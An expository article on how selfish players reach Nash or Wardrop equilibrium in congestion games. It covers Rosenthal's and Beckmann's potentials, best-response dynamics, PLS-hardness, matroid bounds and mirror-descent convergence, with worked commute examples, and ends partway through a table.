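# How Self-Interested Learners Reach Nash Equilibrium in Congestion Games

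## Congestion games, equilibrium and the potential function

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who choose among shared facilities and get in one another's way. The standard example is drivers picking routes through a road network, and another is data packets in a telecommunications network. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. Much of the interest in them concerns how players reach a Nash equilibrium, the state in which no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone. Players at an equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but Sandholm (1997) remarked in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* that this hardly matters unless one can explain how they got there. Chen and Lu (2016) note in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* that computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game appears to be hard, so ordinary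 players may not find one in any reasonable time. The prospects are better in congestion games because they have a potential, a single function of everyone's choices that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone switches strategy.

### A commute as a game

Three drivers leave the same suburb every morning for the same office district. Each crosses the river by bridge or tunnel, then finishes on Station Road. The bridge takes 4 minutes for each car on it, so it takes 4 minutes with one car, 8 with two and 12 with three. The tunnel takes 5 minutes plus 2 for each car in it. Station Road takes 2 minutes for each car, so it always takes 6 because all three drivers use it.

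In general, a congestion game has a finite set of players and a set of resources (here, roads). Each player has a list of permitted strategies, each of which is a set of resources (here, a route). The number of players on a resource *e* is its load, ℓₑ, and a cost function cₑ gives the cost of the resource at each load. A player's cost is the sum of cₑ(ℓₑ) over the resources in their strategy. The cost of a resource depends on how many players use it, not on who they are, though players may have different strategies available. The resources need not form a road network, and Chen and Lu point out that a "path" can be any subset of them. Congestion games with finitely many players, each of noticeable size, are called atomic.

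The commute has only four situations worth distinguishing. The last column gives the potential, which the next few paragraphs explain.

| Cars on bridge | Cars in tunnel | Trip by bridge (min) | Trip by tunnel (min) | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 18 | – | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 13 | 31 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 17 | 39 |

Two cars on the bridge and one in the tunnel is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching routes alone. A bridge driver who moved to the tunnel would be the second car there and take 15 minutes instead of 14, and the tunnel driver would take 18 minutes on the bridge instead of 13. This is an equilibrium even though the bridge trip takes a minute longer than the tunnel trip. With one car on the bridge and two in the tunnel, a tunnel driver could switch and take 14 minutes instead of 15. The most a player could save by moving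 alone is that player's deviation gain, which is one minute for each tunnel driver in this case. A state is an approximate equilibrium if no player's deviation gain exceeds some small stated amount.

### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal's function takes each resource, adds up its cost at load 1, at load 2 and so on up to the current load, and then sums over all resources:

Φ = Σₑ [ cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(ℓₑ) ]

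With three cars on the bridge, the bridge contributes 4 + 8 + 12 = 24 to the potential and Station Road contributes 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, which gives the 36 in the top row. Each road's sum adds up the costs its cars would face on arrival if they arrived one by one. The last car to arrive faces the road's current cost, and since only the number of cars matters, any car can be treated as the last.

Suppose now that one player changes strategy while everyone else stays put. Resources that belong to both the old strategy and the new one keep their load, as do resources that belong to neither, so their terms cancel when one subtracts Φ before the switch from Φ after it. A resource that the player drops goes from load ℓₑ to ℓₑ − 1. Its sum loses exactly its last term, cₑ(ℓₑ), which is what the player was paying there. A resource that the player takes up goes from ℓₑ to ℓₑ + 1, and its sum gains the term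 cₑ(ℓₑ + 1), which is what the player now pays there. What remains is

change in Φ = (sum of cₑ(ℓₑ + 1) over resources taken up) − (sum of cₑ(ℓₑ) over resources dropped).

The player's own cost changes by the same amount as Φ, because the resources the player kept cost the same as before. In the commute, the driver who switches from the crowded bridge to the empty tunnel replaces a term of 12 with one of 7, which saves 5 minutes and lowers Φ from 36 to 31. The argument does not require costs to rise with load, so it also holds for resources whose costs fall as more players use them.

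The smallest useful test case has two players and two links, each with a cost equal to its load. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, call it the game of two balls and two bins. If the players share a link, Φ = 1 + 2 = 3 and each pays 2. If they split, Φ = 1 + 1 = 2 and each pays 1. A player who leaves a shared link saves 1 as Φ drops by 1, and a player who breaks up a split loses 1 as Φ rises by 1. The two ways of splitting are pure Nash equilibria, pure meaning that nobody randomises. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin. Whichever link a player considers, the other player is there half the time, so the expected cost is 1.5 on both links and no change helps. (Once players randomise, the average value of Φ over their random choices takes the place of Φ itself.)

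A finite congestion game has finitely many states, so at least one of them has the lowest potential. No player can do better by switching alone from that state, so it is a pure Nash equilibrium. Players who switch one at a time, each to their own advantage, must eventually stop, because each switch lowers the potential and there are only finitely many states.

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalized Rosenthal's potential function by defining a potential game as any game with a function that changes, when one player switches strategy, by exactly that player's change in cost. They proved that every finite potential game can be rewritten, strategy for strategy, as a congestion game. So any convergence proof for finite games that relies only on an exact potential is a proof about congestion games. As Sandholm notes, however, the number of resources required for the rewriting grows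 exponentially with the number of players, and the equivalence fails for a continuum of players.

### Wardrop equilibrium and Beckmann's potential

A rush hour has thousands of cars, each with little effect on its own. Nonatomic games idealise this by treating traffic as a continuous flow in which each driver's effect is negligible. Drivers with the same home and workplace form a group, and each group has a fixed amount of traffic to spread over its routes. The load of a road is the total flow on it, and a route still costs the sum of its roads' costs.

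The corresponding notion of equilibrium came from British road engineering. Planners assessed a proposed road by guessing the speeds on it and assigning every vehicle to the quickest route. But speed depends on flow, as Wardrop observed in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), so the redistributed traffic changes the speeds used in the forecast. Wardrop proposed instead that, among the routes available to the same drivers, traffic would settle where "journey times on all the routes actually used are equal" and no unused route would be faster for a single vehicle. This state is called a Wardrop equilibrium.

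Now let the commute have three thousand cars instead of three, with the same formulas applied to traffic in thousands. If *x* thousand cars take the bridge, the two crossings take the same time when 4x = 5 + 2(3 − x). This puts about 1.83 thousand cars on the bridge and 1.17 thousand in the tunnel, and either crossing takes 7⅓ minutes. The one-minute gap from the atomic game has closed because each driver is now treated as negligible, so switching roads doesn't change the time on the road they join. More generally, *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) cites a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that the Nash equilibria of a network game with finitely many players approach a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

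Wardrop could solve the case of parallel routes directly, but offered only a general line of approach for whole networks. The step that made networks tractable came from Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten, in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955). They constructed a minimisation problem whose optimality conditions coincide with Wardrop's criterion. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, the book received eight favourable reviews, and not one reviewer noticed the importance of this result. The book's own model let the amount of travel vary with congestion. Others, among them Jorgensen in a 1963 master's thesis, wrote down the version with fixed traffic, which is the one that matters here. Its objective is Beckmann's potential:

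Φ = Σₑ ∫ cₑ(z) dz, each integral running from 0 to the load ℓₑ.

This is the continuous limit of Rosenthal's sum, in which infinitesimally small cars arrive one after another and each incurs the cost on arrival.

Add a little traffic, ε, to one route *r*. The load on each road of that route rises by ε, and the integral for the road grows by roughly cₑ(ℓₑ) times ε. Summing over the roads of the route, Φ grows by ε times the cost of the route. Writing hᵣ for the traffic on route *r* and cᵣ for the cost of that route,

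∂Φ/∂hᵣ = cᵣ.

The cost of a route is the partial derivative of the potential with respect to the traffic on that route. Most convergence results for congestion games rely on this identity or an approximation of it, and Sandholm uses it to define potential games with a continuum of players.

When no road gets faster as it fills up, Φ is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The derivative of one road's integral with respect to its load is the cost function cₑ, which never falls, so the integral is a convex function of load. The load is a sum of route flows, so the integral is also convex as a function of those flows. Φ is the sum of these integrals over all roads, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

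The derivative and convexity of Φ imply that the flows that minimise Φ are exactly the Wardrop equilibria. To see that every minimiser is an equilibrium, suppose that at a minimiser some group used a route *r* although another of its routes, *q*, cost less. Moving a small amount ε of traffic from *r* to *q* would change Φ by about ε(c_q − c_r), which is negative, so Φ would not have been at its minimum.

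For the converse, let *h* be a Wardrop equilibrium and *h′* any other way of routing the same traffic. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, which here means

Φ(h′) ≥ Φ(h) + Σᵣ cᵣ(h) · (h′ᵣ − hᵣ).

With route costs fixed at their values under *h*, each group already sends all its traffic along its lowest-cost routes, so rerouting cannot reduce its total cost. The sum on the right therefore cannot be negative, so Φ(h′) ≥ Φ(h) and *h* minimises Φ.

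Since Φ is continuous and the set of possible flows is closed and bounded, Φ has a minimum, and so an equilibrium exists. If costs strictly increase with load, the equilibrium loads are unique, although different assignments of drivers to routes can produce the same loads.

Every minimiser of the potential is an equilibrium, but without convexity an equilibrium need not be a minimiser. Sandholm describes a population choosing between two options that each become more attractive as more people take them. An even split is an equilibrium because no negligible person gains by moving, yet it maximises the potential when the potential is defined in terms of costs. The slightest imbalance sends people towards the more popular option.

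Because of this identity, groups of drivers can carry out gradient descent on Φ by responding to their route costs. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a small step in the direction in which a function falls fastest, then returns to the set of allowed points if the step has left it. Applying it to Φ requires the partial derivative for every route, which is the route's cost. A group that moves traffic off its high-cost routes, in proportion to their cost, therefore performs its share of a gradient step on Φ. When all groups do this at once, they perform the whole step, though no driver has computed Φ or needs to know that it exists. Chen and Lu extend this observation to groups that react with different strengths and to mirror descent, a wider family of rules that measure the distance between strategies in other ways.

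The resemblance is only in direction. A large enough step downhill can overshoot the minimum and increase Φ. With atomic players, the drop in Φ is guaranteed to equal a player's saving only when one player switches at a time. If two players who share a link both move to the other link, each expects to save 1, but Φ stays at 3.

The potential function also depends on a symmetry. An extra driver on one route slows drivers on another only through the roads the two routes share, so the effect is the same in both directions. This symmetry fails at a junction where the main road delays the side street more than the side street delays the main road, and the potential function then no longer exists. Correa and Stier-Moses explain that in such cases one generally cannot find the equilibrium by minimising a convex function.

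The potential generally differs from total travel time, which is each road's load times its cost, summed over all roads. Sandholm shows that the two are proportional in nonatomic games where all roads are equally sensitive to congestion. In an extreme example from Correa and Stier-Moses, one unit of traffic chooses between a link that always costs 1 and a link that costs its load raised to a large power. At equilibrium everyone takes the second link, for a total of 1, but diverting a small fraction of the traffic to the first link would bring the total close to 0.

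### Feedback, regret and convergence

How drivers adjust depends on what they learn about travel times. Suppose two cars take the bridge and one takes the tunnel. With full feedback, a bridge driver learns the travel time of every route, 14 minutes by bridge and 15 had they gone by tunnel. With semi-bandit feedback, they learn the time on each resource they used, 8 minutes on the bridge and 6 on Station Road, but nothing about the tunnel. With bandit feedback, they learn only their total travel time, 14 minutes.

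Chen and Lu distinguish two settings that "full" feedback could describe. In the full-information model, players know the cost functions and can work out what an untried route would have cost if they had taken it. In the bulletin-board model, they see only the costs that arose. The board would show the tunnel trip at 13 minutes, but a bridge driver who switched would have taken longer by adding to the tunnel's congestion. The two figures agree for a continuous flow, where one driver's effect on congestion is negligible. Bandit feedback makes little sense for a group that can split its flow over every route, since the group would then observe every route's cost.

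A player's regret over many rounds is their total cost minus the total cost of the best single route in hindsight, with the other players' choices left as they were. A driver who shares the tunnel with one other car on three mornings spends 45 minutes in total. The bridge would have taken 42, so the driver's regret is 3 minutes. If the driver then switches to the bridge for good and the others keep their routes, the regret stays at 3 minutes and the average per morning shrinks towards zero. A no-regret rule keeps average regret near zero or below, whatever the other players do.

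A selfish player can reasonably want to have no regret, but having none does not by itself produce a Nash equilibrium. Chen and Lu note that, in general, arbitrary no-regret rules lead only to the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over everyone's joint choices under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.

Play can converge to equilibrium in two senses. In last-iterate convergence, the play itself approaches equilibrium. In average-iterate convergence, only the average of play over time has to. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between two links, each with a travel time equal to its load, and all drivers take one link on even days and the other on odd days. The average approaches an even split, which is the equilibrium, but the play itself never does, because every day all drivers take a link with travel time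 1 while the other has travel time 0.

Best-iterate convergence, in the sense used here, means that the deviation gain averaged over rounds becomes small, so that most rounds are near equilibrium. This describes play on actual days, but it guarantees nothing about any particular day. Traffic that was in equilibrium except on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it bunched up on one link, would meet the definition because the bad days become ever rarer, even though they never stop. Chen and Lu make the same criticism of earlier results of this type, noting that the near-equilibrium rounds need not be concentrated towards the end and that a very late round can still be far from equilibrium.

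## Players who change route one at a time

The simplest way for players to adapt is to take turns. At each step, one player switches to a route with a lower cost, while everyone else's choices stay fixed. Game theorists call this better-response dynamics, or best-response dynamics if the player always picks the lowest-cost route. Play stops when it reaches a pure Nash equilibrium.

### Why play stops

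Each switch lowers the potential by the amount the player saves, so no state can recur and play in a finite game must stop. This holds whatever order the players move in, and whether they choose the best route or just a better one.

The same argument limits the number of switches. If every improving switch saves at least δ, play stops after at most

(highest Φ − lowest Φ) / δ

switches. In the commute with three drivers, Φ lies between 31 and 39 and no improving switch saves less than 1 minute, so there can be at most 8 switches. The bound is loose here. The longest sequence starts with all three cars in the tunnel and ends two switches later, as Φ falls from 39 to 32 and then to 31.

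The argument requires players to know how long an untried route would take once they joined it. Suppose drivers instead rely on a bulletin board of current travel times. At the equilibrium, with two cars on the bridge, the board shows 14 minutes by bridge and 13 by tunnel, so a bridge driver switches and ends up taking 15. The board now shows 10 minutes by bridge, so a tunnel driver switches and takes 14. This restores the equilibrium and the misleading times, so the drivers keep switching forever, even though they move one at a time.

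Everyone using a resource must also incur the same cost. If players have their own cost functions, there is in general no potential function. According to *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics* (2008), Milchtaich showed that best responses can then cycle.

### The detour game

Play can stop at a bad equilibrium. For example, two players might each have a short route and a detour that uses the other player's short route. Player 1 chooses between {x1} and {x2, y}, and player 2 between {x2} and {x1, y}. The cost of using x1 or x2 equals that road's load, and the cost of using y is 0.4 times its load.

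| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| short | detour | 2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| detour | short | 2.4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| detour | detour | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Both players taking their short routes is an equilibrium, and so is both taking their detours. If both players left their detours together, each would save 0.8. But a player who switched alone would join the other player on the short road and raise their own cost from 1.8 to 2. When players change route one at a time, they can therefore leave the detour equilibrium only if one of them accepts a worse route for a while.

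If play starts with one player on each kind of route, the outcome depends on who moves first. The player on the detour can cut their cost from 2.4 to 1, which lowers Φ to 2. The player on the short route can cut theirs from 2 to 1.8, which lowers Φ only to 3.2. Both moves are best responses, and either one ends play. The state with both players on detours is a local minimum of Φ, because no single switch lowers Φ from there, but it is not the global minimum.

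Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) proved in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* that, with linear costs, Φ at a pure equilibrium is at most twice its minimum. In the detour game it is 1.6 times the minimum.

### How long play can take

The bound on the number of switches can be very large even for a game with a short description. Suppose costs are whole numbers no larger than K, so every improving switch saves at least 1. With *n* players and *m* resources, Φ is a sum of at most *nm* costs, so the bound is *nmK*. Each extra digit in the costs therefore makes the bound ten times as large. A game with three players, three roads and 30-digit costs fits on half a page but has a bound of about 10³¹.

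A game this small cannot have a sequence of moves that long, because it has few states and no state can recur. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn, *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020), give an upper bound of 2 to the power *mn* on the number of states, which is 512 for three players and three resources. A long sequence therefore needs both many states and costs of very different sizes. Computer scientists call a process polynomial, and consider it reasonably fast, if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description. Neither bound is polynomial in general.

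Some games come close to these bounds. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, built one in which the players' best responses imitate a binary counter. Each digit of the counter is a group of players that includes a "bit player", who has one strategy for 0 and another for 1, and a "reset player". While the bit player goes from 0 to 1, the reset player temporarily changes strategy, and the group's remaining players change theirs in response. Their moves relieve the congestion on the 0 strategy of every lower digit, so returning to 0 becomes the best response for the lower bit players. When the reset player changes back, the congestion returns and the lower digits can start counting again.

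Each of these switches lowers both the mover's cost and Φ. The counting can continue because a switch that lowers one player's cost may raise other players' costs, which gives them a new reason to move. The costs in each group are many times larger than those in the group below, so a single switch high up frees enough potential for a whole new count lower down. A counter with 40 digits passes through more than a trillion numbers, while the number of players grows only as the square of the number of digits.

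In the counter, a different order of moves might have ended play sooner. But Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar had already shown in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004) that some games have starting states from which players need exponentially many improving switches to reach any equilibrium, no matter who moves when or which improvement they choose. This result does not depend on any unproven assumption.

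### Is there a faster way to find an equilibrium?

Even a planner who knows every cost function may have no general shortcut for computing an equilibrium without following the players' switches. The main evidence for this comes from the class PLS (polynomial local search), which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988. A problem in PLS has a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a cost and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a solution with no better neighbour. There must be polynomial-time procedures for producing a starting solution, computing the cost of any solution, and finding a better neighbour or establishing that none exists.

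Finding a pure equilibrium fits this description. The solutions are the states of the game, the cost is Φ, and two states are neighbours if they differ by one player's switch. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the problem is also PLS-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PLS. This hardness result applies to any algorithm, but it assumes that some problems in PLS can't be solved in polynomial time. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) showed in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding mixed equilibria is intractable as well.

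Ackermann and colleagues later gave another proof, which starts from the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that moving any one point to the other group would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Finding such a division is PLS-complete. To turn this problem into a congestion game, they make each point a player and each link a resource whose delay is zero with one user and equal to the link's weight with two. Each player either uses all of their point's links or takes an alternative with a fixed delay of half those links' total weight.

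A player who joins has a delay equal to the total weight of their links to others who have joined. Joining reduces the player's delay exactly when less than half of their link weight leads to people who have already joined. Most of the weight then leads to people outside, so joining increases the total weight of the links between the two groups. The increase is always twice the reduction in the player's delay, and the same holds for a player who leaves. An equilibrium is therefore a division in which no single move increases the weight between the groups, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also find such divisions quickly.

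Fabrikant and colleagues showed that the problem stays PLS-complete if the game is symmetric, meaning that all players have the same strategies. For each original player, they add an extra resource to all of that player's strategies, then let everyone choose from the combined set. The extra resource adds no delay for one user and a very large delay for two. At equilibrium, exactly one player uses each extra resource, so the result is an equilibrium of the original game with the players relabelled. The problem is also PLS-complete for road networks if drivers may have different origins and destinations.

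### Symmetric networks and matroids

If all drivers travel between the same two points of a network, and costs never fall with load, a planner can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with *n* parallel lanes that hold one car each, and give the *k*-th lane the road's cost at load *k*. In the commute, the bridge's three lanes cost 4, 8 and 12, and the tunnel's cost 7, 9 and 11. Three cars cross the river at the lowest total cost by using the lanes costing 4, 7 and 8. Adding 12 for Station Road gives 31, the lowest value of Φ. In general, the minimum-cost flow through the lanes minimises Φ, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

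Even when an equilibrium is easy to compute, drivers may take exponentially long to reach one. Ackermann and colleagues constructed symmetric networks with starting states from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long. They took a slow game in which drivers have different origins and destinations. They then connected all the origins to one common start, and all the destinations to one common end, by roads with no delay for one car and a prohibitive delay for two. Drivers who begin on separate connecting roads never share one, so they behave as they did in the slow game.

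Best responses reliably reach equilibrium fast when the strategies have a structure called a matroid. In a matroid, all of a player's strategies contain the same number of resources, called the rank, and the player can get from any strategy to a lowest-cost one by trading resources one for one, without any trade raising the cost. Examples include choosing one link out of several, choosing any three servers from a list, and choosing links that connect all the points of a network without a loop. Routes through a network generally lack this structure, because a driver may have to give up one long road for two short ones.

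Ackermann and colleagues proved that players with matroid strategies reach an equilibrium within *n*² × *m* × rank best responses, for any cost functions. Their proof lists every possible cost of every resource, at most *nm* numbers, in increasing order and replaces each cost with its position in the list. A best response consists of one-for-one trades for cheaper resources, so it also lowers the sum of the player's positions. Rosenthal's potential, computed from the positions, is a whole number no larger than *n*² × *m* × rank, and it falls by at least 1 with every best response.

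The ranking argument fails for one-for-two trades. A player who swaps a resource costing 10 for two costing 6 and 3 saves 1. But if these are the only costs on the list, their positions are 3, 2 and 1, so the total of positions stays at 3. Ackermann and colleagues showed that if the players' strategies lack the matroid structure, some arrangement of shared resources and rising costs does produce exponentially long sequences of best responses. Their construction is a binary counter built from one-for-two trades.

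In the commute, each driver only swaps the bridge for the tunnel, so the matroid bound applies. With three drivers, three roads and a rank of 2, it allows at most 54 best responses. This is looser than the earlier bound of 8, but it would still be 54 if the travel times had thirty digits. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) extends the result to perfect equilibria, which survive small mistakes by the players. In symmetric matroid games, best responses in a slightly perturbed version of the game reach a perfect equilibrium within the same bound.

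### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Long sequences seem to depend on players who chase tiny savings, so one remedy is to let them ignore small ones. Chien and Sinclair (2011), in *Convergence to approximate Nash equilibria in congestion games*, studied players who switch only if doing so cuts their cost by more than a fraction ε, such as 10 per cent. Play stops at an approximate equilibrium in which the tolerated gain is a share of each player's own cost. They assumed that the game is symmetric and that one more user multiplies the cost of a resource by at most a factor α. Costs proportional to load satisfy this condition with α = 2. If the player with the largest percentage saving always moves next, play stops within about

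(*n*α / ε) × ln(*n*C)

switches, where C is the highest cost any player can face.

The proof shows that every switch reduces the potential Φ by at least a fraction ε/(α*n*). Φ is never more than the sum of all the players' costs, so the player with the highest cost pays at least Φ/*n*. That player could have copied the mover's new strategy for at most α times what the mover pays for it, yet its best percentage saving was no larger than the mover's. The mover's cost before the switch was therefore at least 1/α of the highest cost, and so at least Φ/(α*n*). The mover saves more than a fraction ε of that cost, and Φ falls by the amount saved.

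With 100 players, α = 2, a threshold of 10 per cent and costs of up to a million, the bound is about 37,000 switches. Adding a digit to the maximum cost adds about 4,600 switches to this bound but multiplies the simple bound by ten. Chien and Sinclair proved a similar bound for any order of moves in which every player regularly gets a turn. Finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete in games that satisfy their conditions, so the fast convergence depends on players ignoring small improvements.

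Without these conditions, tolerance does not guarantee quick convergence. Each switch in the binary counter cuts the mover's cost by at least half, so players who ignored savings of 10 per cent would still make every switch. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, proved that even approximate equilibria are PLS-complete to find in general. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, the same paper includes games that satisfy the condition on α but are not symmetric, where, from some starting state, every sequence of sufficiently large improvements is exponentially long.

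Coordinating players' moves can help where free play fails. For games with linear costs, symmetric or not, Caragiannis and colleagues found a polynomial sequence of best responses that ends with no player able to cut their cost by much more than half. Their algorithm sorts players into blocks by the cost each would face alone and starts with the high-cost blocks. While one block settles, its members may move only for savings of roughly half or more, while members of the next block may move for almost any saving. Selfish players would have no reason to follow these rules.

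Slow games may also be rare, which is another defence of free play. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) lets an adversary design the game, then adds a little independent random noise to every cost. If players move only when they save more than a fixed percentage, the expected number of switches is polynomial from any starting state and in any order of moves, even in asymmetric games. The slow games thus depend on exactly tuned costs. However, the noise has the same absolute scale on every resource, so it is much larger than the smallest costs in a construction like the binary counter. The counter would still work if the errors were only 1 per cent of each cost.

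### When everyone moves at once

All of these results assume that players take turns. In the game of two balls and two bins, if two players share a link and choose their best responses at the same time, both move to the other link. In the next round they both move back, and this repeats forever while Φ stays at 3, because each player chooses the link that would be better if the other stayed put.

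Simultaneous moves can raise the potential. When all three commuters are on the bridge, each takes 18 minutes and expects 13 in the tunnel. They all switch, each takes 17 minutes, and Φ rises from 36 to 39. Each driver now expects a 10-minute trip over an empty bridge, so all three return to it the next morning and again take 18 minutes. In equilibrium, no trip would take more than 14 minutes.

Randomness can break the cycle. If the two players on the shared link each toss a coin to decide whether to switch links, exactly one of them moves half the time, and play stops once that happens. Players who can divide their traffic can instead move only a small part of it in each round, so that costs change little before everyone checks them again.

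## Traffic as a continuous flow that follows the gradient

If a continuous flow of traffic adjusts a little at a time, it can settle even though everyone moves at once. Chen and Lu proved that such traffic approaches a Wardrop equilibrium under a family of adjustment rules. They also bounded how long this takes and showed that the traffic stays near the equilibrium afterwards.

### The daily adjustment

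Chen and Lu divide a total flow of 1 equally among *n* populations. Drivers in the same population have the same permitted routes and choose among them at random with the same probabilities. Each population is large enough that the share of its drivers on each route matches those probabilities. After each round, a bulletin board posts the cost of every route, and all drivers adjust their probabilities before the next round.

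Each driver in a population cares only about their own trip. Drivers in the same population behave alike because they start with the same probabilities, see the same board and follow the same rule, not because a single decision-maker controls them. A delivery firm that controlled a tenth of the traffic would consider how its own vans slow one another down, and Chen and Lu note that this would be a different game.

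Suppose a population's current flow is *x*, with xᵣ on route *r*, and the posted cost of that route is cᵣ. The population's next flow is the permitted flow *z* that minimises

η · Σᵣ cᵣzᵣ + D(z, x).

The sum is the total cost of *z* with route costs held at their current values, and D measures how far *z* is from *x*. Without D, the whole population would switch to the lowest-cost route. The step size η, which may differ between populations, sets how strongly a population reacts to costs. This method is mirror descent, and the choice of D determines the particular update rule.

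If D is half the sum of the squared differences, ½ Σᵣ (zᵣ − xᵣ)², the result is gradient descent. The population subtracts η times the cost of each route from the flow on it, then moves to the nearest permitted flow. With only two routes, flow shifts from the higher-cost route to the lower-cost one. The amount is η/2 times the difference in cost, or all the flow on the higher-cost route if that is less.

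Setting D to Σᵣ zᵣ ln(zᵣ/xᵣ) gives multiplicative weights, in which the population multiplies the flow on each route by e^(−ηcᵣ) and then rescales the flows to keep its total unchanged. Multiplication can't add flow to an empty route, so every route needs some traffic at the start. Chen and Lu assume an even initial split.

In a game with two roads, a single population of size 1 chooses between road one, which has cost *y* when its load is *y*, and road two, which has cost y/2 at the same load. The costs are equal when road one carries 1/3 of the traffic and road two carries 2/3. If road one carries *x*, the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x)²/4, which is 1/6 at the equilibrium.

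If all the traffic starts on road one and follows gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, each round moves an amount of traffic to road two equal to a quarter of the cost difference. The cost difference is 1.5 times the distance between road one's share of the traffic and 1/3, so each round removes 0.375 of that distance and leaves 0.625.

| Round | Flow on road one | Cost of road one | Cost of road two | Potential above minimum |
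|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.252 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.282 | 0.008 |

The last column equals ¾ of the squared distance from 1/3, so it shrinks by a factor of 0.625², or about 0.39, each round.

### Why the potential falls every round

Route costs are the partial derivatives of the potential Φ, so the board in effect posts its gradient. If all populations have the same step size, their combined move is an ordinary step of mirror descent on Φ. If the step sizes differ, some populations move further than others for the same cost difference, so the traffic as a whole no longer moves in the direction of that step. Chen and Lu's proof covers both cases by extending an argument that Birnbaum, Devanur and Xiao made for equal step sizes.

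Each population acts as if the posted costs would still hold tomorrow. They will not, because everyone is moving, so the proof has to limit the error this causes. If no road's cost rises faster than *b* per unit of load, and a road's load changes by Δ, then its cost changes by at most bΔ along the way. Its contribution to Φ therefore differs from the estimate at posted costs by at most bΔ²/2. Φ is called λ-smooth if, for any move from a flow *x* to a flow *x′*, these errors add up to no more than λ times the total distance moved:

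Φ(x′) ≤ Φ(x) + Σ c · (x′ − x) + λ Σᵢ D(x′ᵢ, xᵢ).

The first sum runs over all routes of all populations, at the costs posted under *x*, and the second runs over the populations.

Now suppose that no population has a step size above 1/λ. Then λ is at most 1/ηᵢ for each population *i*, and one can replace it to get

Φ(x′) ≤ Φ(x) + Σᵢ [ cᵢ · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + D(x′ᵢ, xᵢ)/ηᵢ ].

Each bracket contains only one population's move and, apart from a constant and a factor of ηᵢ, is the quantity that population minimises. Staying where it was would have made the bracket zero, so the flow the population chooses makes it zero or less. Φ therefore never rises, even though no population takes account of what the others are doing.

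In the first round of the two-road game, 0.25 of the traffic leaves a road that costs 1 for one that costs 0. If costs stayed at their posted values, this would lower Φ by 0.25. The error in this estimate is ¾ of the square of the amount moved, about 0.047, so Φ falls by 0.203. The distance D for this move is the square of the amount moved, which makes the error ¾D. So λ = 1 is more than large enough, and the theorem covers any step up to 1.

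### How long it takes

The potential could in principle keep falling by ever smaller amounts and stall above its minimum. Convexity rules this out. Let *q* be a flow that minimises Φ. The proof uses the fact that *x′* is the best choice available to a population, so moving slightly from *x′* towards *q* can't improve it. For gradient descent, this means

η Σᵣ cᵣ(x′ᵣ − qᵣ) ≤ Σᵣ (x′ᵣ − xᵣ)(qᵣ − x′ᵣ).

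Expanding the squares in D shows that the right-hand side equals D(q, x) − D(q, x′) − D(x′, x). So if the new flow costs more than *q* at the posted prices, the population must have moved closer to *q* by a corresponding amount. Chen and Lu prove the same bound for the other rules in the family.

The next step is to put this into the bound on Φ(x′). The change from *x* to *x′* is the change from *x* to *q* plus the change from *q* to *x′*. Since Φ is convex, Φ(x) plus the posted cost of the change from *x* to *q* is at most Φ(q). The bound just derived covers the change from *q* to *x′*, and its term −D(x′, x) cancels the matching term in the bound on Φ(x′). What remains is

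Φ(x′) − Φ(q) ≤ Σᵢ [ D(qᵢ, xᵢ) − D(qᵢ, x′ᵢ) ] / ηᵢ.

Adding this up over T rounds makes the right-hand side telescope, because the distance left after one round is the distance at the start of the next. Only the starting distance survives, with a negative term that one can drop. On the left are T gaps between Φ and its minimum, and the last gap is the smallest because Φ never rises. Therefore

gap after T rounds ≤ (1/T) · Σᵢ D(qᵢ, starting flow of i) / ηᵢ.

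If every step size is at least η and every population starts within a distance γ of *q*, the gap is at most ε after *n*γ/(ηε) rounds. Halving the gap may therefore take twice as many rounds.

Chen and Lu (2014), in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games with Splittable Flows*, the first version of the work, derived these convergence times for the two main rules:

| Rule | Rounds until the gap is at most ε | With every step equal to 1/λ |
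|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/(*n*ηε) | 2*mbd*/(*n*ε) |
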